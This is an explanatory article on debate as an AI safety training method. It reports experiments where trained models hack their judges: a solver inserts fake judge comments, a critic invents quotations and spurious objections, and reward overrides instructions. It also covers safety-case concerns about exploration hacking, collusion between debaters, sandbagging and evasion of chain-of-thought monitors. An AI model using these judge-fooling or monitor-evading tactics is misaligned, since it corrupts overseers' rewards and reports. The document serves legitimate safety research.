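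probability of preferring the first speech = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the values of the two speeches. If one speech leaves the judge 80 per cent confident and the other 60 per cent, the model learns to prefer the first about 80 per cent of the time.

The team trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time. On 433 test questions, this judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those that had only imitated transcripts. Similar training made consultants more persuasive, raising their win rate from 36 to 50 per cent, but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

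After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used as a judge in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the trained judge in particular.

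The judge did nearly as well when it read two consultants side by side, and single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates. Replies to the opponent therefore seem to have contributed little. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A solver and a critic in one model

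Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. The questions were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as Alice and then criticised it as Bob. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. For each debate, it decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it sided with Alice six times out of eight, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

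The system trained both roles together, using about half of each batch to train Alice and the other half to train Bob. It picked one turn of a debate at random, left everything before it unchanged, and generated several versions of that turn. Each version led to a verdict, and training reinforced the more successful versions.

The team compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution, and with RLVR, in which a program compares her answer with the known one. For debate and RLAIF, the researchers used the known answers only to evaluate the runs on problems kept out of the training set.

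### Measuring whether Alice fools the judge

Their measure of the judge is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for a judge that is always right, about 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN the number it rejects.

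Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct. The judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so its MCC is 0.61. Alice then learns to write more persuasively without getting better at mathematics. The judge now accepts all 70 correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.94, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.39.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, and it is less sensitive than accuracy to how many solutions are correct.

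### What debate changed

Under ordinary RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily and Alice's accuracy declined after its peak. With debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its highest value. Peak accuracy on the held-back problems was:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, with the judge seeing only the solution | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| RLVR, with an automatic checker | 77.30% |

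The checker result shows roughly how well this model could do with a reliable reward. It is 4.67 points above RLAIF (77.30 against 72.63). Debate, at 74.74, gained 2.11 of those points, which is the 45 per cent of the gap that the team says debate recovered.

That percentage is uncertain because the RLVR figure comes from a single training run. If RLVR's peak had been one point higher, debate would have recovered 37 per cent of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57 per cent. The RLAIF figure combines three runs and the debate figure combines four. The team calculates a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak is really higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledges that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

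The researchers care more about the stability than about the two points. When a task has known answers, a developer can see when accuracy peaks and keep the version of the model from that point in training. Without known answers, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising as the model gets worse. If a method keeps accuracy near its peak, the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop training.

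Training was slower under debate than under RLAIF, which complicates this comparison. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training alone would delay judge hacking. But accuracy under debate stopped rising about 40 per cent of the way through and did not then decline as it did under RLAIF, so slow training probably isn't the whole explanation. An RLAIF run at the same slow pace would help to separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

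### What the models learned to write

Without an opponent, Alice began to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

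With an opponent, Alice did not learn the same tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

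Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he almost never conceded. The reward had overridden the instructions, and he ended up behaving the same way when the team instead asked him only for the strongest evidence against Alice.

Training also overcame an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed the instruction at first, and once wrote in her solution that she was supposed to get it wrong. After training, she stopped following it and reached about her usual peak accuracy. The team calls this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a habit the model has learned.

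To check whether the two roles were still improving, the researchers had Alice play against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved for roughly the first 40 per cent of the steps and Bob for the first quarter. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018.

### Why judge hacking spreads easily

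The experiments also suggest that a model learns to persuade a judge more easily than it learns mathematics. Under RLVR, the model earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, because part of what it had learned applied only to the training problems. The difference was much smaller when the judge was a model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on most others, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, Alice may need only a few problems on which she can fool the judge to learn to do it everywhere.

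Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, Alice had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, which is similar to factored evaluation. Her accuracy peaked lower than under ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. The team suspects that the format led her to put less effort into the mathematics. This one experiment doesn't refute factored evaluation, because a single judge still read the whole solution and no expert challenged the steps.

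### A weaker judge needs an extra reply

In another experiment, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve any problem itself. During training, the judge's MCC was most stable when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less stable with the critique alone, and least stable with no critic. Accuracy was also highest with the reply and lowest with no critic. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and one critique.

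Alice's reply made no difference with the normal judge. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, who found that a single critique accounted for nearly all of the benefit of debate between untrained models. A reply is most useful when the critic makes things up and the judge can't check. The weakened judge couldn't check Bob's claims, and he invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said that she had misread the question. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details.

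The extra turn improved the verdicts, but the text of the debates was still poor and the arguments were no more honest. Bob used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and Alice did the same in her replies and accused him of deception.

### Keeping the critic from winning everything

All these results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues.

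A bias towards the critic can push Alice to write more convincing solutions, but if Bob wins every time, she can't learn from the results, because a correct solution gets the same zero as a wrong one. Bob has a built-in advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution, while her solution has to withstand any critique.

The researchers tried limiting Bob's visible text to 50, 100 and 150 words, and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit his private reasoning. All three limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

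With a word limit, a critic may not have enough room to explain a real flaw. A hundred words are plenty for "the third line should be 14, not 41", but they may not be enough to explain why firms that applied for a wage subsidy differ from those that didn't. If the judge misses such flaws, Alice earns reward for them. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, training by debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They want a restriction that still lets the critic explain flaws.

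Length is only part of Bob's difficulty. In a separate experiment, the team trained him using the known answers, while Alice's solutions came from a fixed model. When his reward depended on his own verdict about each solution, he learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well. When it depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic can therefore know more than it manages to convey to the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too unwilling to change its mind.

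### When the critic misleads the judge but accuracy still rises

A 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, but its results were less reassuring. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training continued.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the critic's objections make the judge reject 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers. That difference could disappear as the critic improves.

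Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to how easy the other team's task was. That team used Qwen3-30B-A3B and an older set of problems, MATH. Before training, the model could already solve most of the problems and tell whether most solutions were correct. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. DeepMind's model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. A critic that can't get much better at finding real errors may have little to gain except from rhetoric.

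In DeepMind's early runs without word limits, the critic also ended up exploiting the judge, so an unrestrained critic was a problem in both experiments. Their results differ on whether debate can keep the judge reliable once developers have balanced the game.

### Does the critic have to be trained at all?

In place of training, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate empirically, used a method that can strengthen each player separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That came to about 52,500 pieces of text per question and cost around $500. A weaker model then scored every debate.

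The researchers then used selection to simulate training. They strengthened the solver by drawing several of its solutions at random and keeping the one with the best score. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest is selected about 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. They strengthened the critic in the same way, keeping the critique that lowered the solution's score most.

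The experiments used 28 questions on programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on the programming questions and the puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

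If a fixed critic is enough, the competition at the centre of debate may be unnecessary. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and they think that Bob has to train along with Alice.

The difference in method could explain the disagreement. Long training, unlike selection, can teach Alice a new trick that works on every question, and if that trick gets past a fixed critic, Bob would have to adapt. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions. On two of its three tasks, the solver was also close to the highest possible accuracy once it could reply to the critic, so a better critic could add little. The group doesn't consider its result conclusive, because random variation in the samples could have hidden a small benefit.

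### Rewarding a critic for real flaws

Bob gets the same reward for an invented flaw that convinces the judge as for a real one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in a system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the system partly because rewarding correct final answers doesn't ensure correct reasoning. A model can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out, and many proofs don't end in a number.

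The team first trained a verifier, which lists the problems in a proof and gives it 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the verifier earned

reward = 1 − |its score − the experts' score|

The verifier could get full reward for a correct score even if its reason was wrong. For example, if the experts scored a proof 0.5 because of a gap in the last step, the verifier could also score it 0.5 but cite a non-existent error in the first step.

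To close it, the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier rates whether the problems are real and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a correct score with an invented reason could receive no reward. The average quality rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But those quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from it, so some improvement was to be expected.

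The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If the proof is worthless, the model earns 0.24 for accurately describing its flaws and nothing for claiming it is perfect. Before the team added this incentive, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

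Human experts checked the finished system's best proofs for competition problems. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The system generated many proofs per problem and put each through up to 64 rounds of checking, so the scores reflect a lot of computation as well as the training.

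Like debate, the method used by Shao and colleagues relies on the idea that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This allowed them to replace human scoring completely in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier decided which of its objections were real. But the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with experts, rather than for winning as Bob is, so the method needs people who can reliably score at least a starting set of proofs. Training Bob requires no such scores, but his reward favours real flaws only to the extent that the judge can recognise them.

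### What mathematics can and can't show

These experiments use mathematics because researchers can check the answers and see when reward no longer matches accuracy. If debate failed to keep a judge reliable even in mathematics, it would be hard to expect it to do better on tasks without clear answers.

The DeepMind experiment may have made debate look worse than it would elsewhere, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. Even after Bob had proved a step wrong, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict. In the theory of debate, one proven error is enough to decide the outcome.

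Other features made the judge's task easier. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, and it could work out the answer to any dispute about a calculation. But no calculation could settle whether the firms in the wage subsidy report are comparable. Kenton and colleagues expect models to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments on such questions. The judge and the debaters were also closely related models, which is more like a company using its last model to train the next one than like people overseeing a far superior system.

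The DeepMind team expects that people will rarely judge individual answers, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. Instead, they would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. Oversight would then rely more on model judges, which gained less from debates than people did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues propose training small models with a small judge, then scoring the results with a much stronger model that was kept out of the training. This would show whether Alice had learned tricks that work only on weak judges. But a trick that also fools the stronger model would look like an improvement, and different models often make the same mistakes.

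## Would a system trained to win debates be honest in use?

Even if a perfect judge rewarded the right side in every training debate, the developer wouldn't know whether the finished system would write an honest report on the wage subsidy outside a debate. That depends on what the system learned from those rewards and how it behaves when no reward follows.

Buhl and colleagues address this gap with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration.

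The 2025 sketch considers an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks. The agent sends back something like a scientific paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a paper can mislead without containing a false sentence.

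Their argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | How it could fail | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good play in the debate game means mostly correct answers | People misjudge the last disputed points in a consistent way | Theorems with strong assumptions, and mixed results with human judges |
| Training has taught the system to play well | The system never tries some of its best arguments | Learning curves that level off, but nothing that rules out holding back |
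| The system stays as accurate in use | Questions change, or the system behaves well only in training | A plan for continued training, but no trial of it with debate |
| The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster | A single mistake is enough | Reasoning about an imagined data centre |

### What the game has to reward

Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument to its end and consults a simulated human judge about each one. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

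The first part requires rules that defeat obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate offers such rules, but only for stable arguments. The second part could fail even with perfect debaters. A researcher who has seen a hundred similar experiments may know that a new one won't work, but have no chain of reasons to give a judge. A false claim may also win if a word changes its meaning between branches of the argument, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Cross-examination protects against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

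The human input also has to be good. If people nearly always accepted that two groups of firms were comparable when a table showed they had the same average size, debaters would learn to steer disputes to such tables. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but concede that judges who do well in mathematics may do worse in other subjects. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

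### Arguments that training never sees

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments during training, is hard to detect from the model's results. Suppose Bob could win debates about subsidy reports by pointing out the discarded subgroups, but never does. His learning curve flattens just as it would if he had used everything he knew.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One idea is to stop training Alice but keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. Another is to have a trusted model make many attempts at each turn and keep the best. This gives a minimum for what further exploration should achieve. They expect developers will also need new methods for looking inside the model.

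They consider this problem easier to define than scheming, because the developer only has to show that the model isn't missing large rewards, not what it wants. That is an advantage if the judge is reliable, but if she isn't, a model that explores more would just find more ways to fool her. They don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that Astra tends to do so without that pressure, and the same overview reports that it is better aligned than its predecessor. But an exploration guarantee would have to work for models with this ability.

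### Could the two debaters work together?

The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so they might share an interest in misleading the judge. Each could ignore the other's weak points and argue only about unimportant ones, and the debate would still look lively to the judge.

Supporters of debate reply that the reward is zero-sum. If Bob exposes one of Alice's lies in one debate in a thousand, he wins that debate and training makes him expose her more often, so any tacit agreement should break down. But if he never exposes her, training has nothing to reinforce, so this reply also depends on an exploration guarantee. Collusion would also undermine the test with a frozen Alice, because a Bob who shares her interest wouldn't attack her.

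Current models show little sign of such leniency. In the DeepMind experiments, Bob became more hostile during training and almost stopped conceding, even when Alice was right. This is some evidence that competition works as intended, although nothing suggests that those models had a shared goal to protect.

The safety case also has to rule out other kinds of collusion. The simulated judge is a model and could misreport what people would say. Another copy of the agent advises the developers directly. Separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the data centre between runs and testing whether the judge model is capable of misreporting people's views deceptively. They leave open whether those tests could rule this out for a very capable judge.

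### Keeping the debates going

If the debates stop after training, a system might meet unfamiliar questions, or behave well only while it expects training to correct it. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing the debates while the system is in use. Every answer and action would be subject to debate, and developers would retrain the system at regular intervals with the same rewards.

As an extra check, a version of the model trained to assess papers would debate the final paper several times, and developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. If each check missed 20 per cent of false papers independently, all five of five checks would miss only 0.03 per cent. But copies of one checker are likely to miss the same papers, so repeating the check could help much less than that.

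An episode at OpenAI shows why testing before release isn't enough. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This supports correcting a system during deployment, although the correction did not come from debate and worked only because people noticed the failures and could recover from them.

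A problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* The same discussion warns that people asked to argue that a system is safe may look for reasons to believe it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that developers of AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this objection because it includes training and continued correction, but it is still an argument about a hypothetical system.

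### Why a single mistake must be affordable

Continued training corrects a mistake only after it has happened. The sketch therefore applies only in low-stakes settings, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If *L* is the largest loss from any one decision, *k* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions and ε the error rate that debate leaves, the total loss is at most proportional to

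*L* × *k* × √*T* + *L* × ε × *T*

The first part comes from the delay before each correction, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks. The second part comes from mistakes that debate doesn't catch, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Both parts are tolerable if *L* is a wasted afternoon, but even a very small ε may be too large if *L* is an irreversible catastrophe.

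Suppose the research agent takes 500 actions in a run, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others. If sabotage requires five harmful actions, the chance of sabotage is about 1 in 6,000 per run. If one harmful action is enough, the chance is about 39 per cent per run and 99 per cent over ten runs, even though the system is still right 99.9 per cent of the time.

A system with harmful goals would concentrate its mistakes rather than spread them at random. Over 1,000 runs, an average error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 500 harmful actions, so the system could take five in each of 100 runs and make no errors in the other 900. The limit therefore has to hold within every run, not just on average. Buhl and colleagues rely on resets and frequent retraining to keep mistakes from accumulating, and they cautiously assume that every remaining error does as much harm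 as possible.

The data centre also has to be secure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger isolation for research and more controls on internet access. These safeguards limit the harm one action can do, and debate training doesn't provide them.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous future systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. They hope that earlier, well-contained systems could help with research on aligning later ones. They also suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

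### Supervising the steps instead of the result

Debate rewards the outcome of a contest. In a 2022 post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising how a system reaches its answer instead. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A system that reviews research on iron supplements could likewise follow a procedure that people approve. Supervising the process works when outcomes take decades to arrive, and it leaves no final score for the system to game.

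Distillation threatens this advantage, because the finished model may not follow the approved steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun train separate models for small steps, such as writing a search query or extracting a relevant passage, and keep them separate when the system runs. Each model then has little room to hide knowledge or pursue a plan of its own. They admit that every neural network still learns partly from results, so they focus on choosing and connecting the parts, while the inside of each part remains opaque.

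They also expect owners to face commercial pressure to train the whole system for one overall score, which would gradually make it impossible to understand the parts separately. They hope that a process-based system could reject such changes, but one reader of the post doubted that its owners would let it. Another thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. That argument is weaker for questions such as the one about the wage subsidy, where people can't easily say which outcome would show that the report was right.

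### Can people trust the reasoning a model writes down?

Modern models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made process to supervise. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards the reasoning directly. The passage is quoted in a discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading such text for signs of danger.

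Rewarding a model's chain of thought can also make it less useful as evidence about the model, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". This advice conflicts with the form of process supervision that uses the chain of thought as a training target.

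Developers now depend heavily on the second use. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored.

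*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) lists the conditions this reliance assumes. The model must need the written reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation behind the answer. A monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better with the reasoning than from actions alone. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all the measures the paper recommends for these conditions.

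A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Qwen and Gemma families on difficult medical diagnoses. In cases where a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of diagnosing correctly without writing out its reasoning, they compared its answers with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, the fact must have mattered in at least a fifth (10 ÷ 50) of the correct answers it gave with the fact.

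By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. The result concerns influences that a model can absorb without much explicit thought, and Bürger and colleagues expect that a plan would be easier to see if it required many consecutive steps of reasoning.

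The trend in the strongest models is less favourable. OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described that limitation as reassuring. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It still aims to preserve the ability to monitor written reasoning, but it concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't depend on what the model writes.
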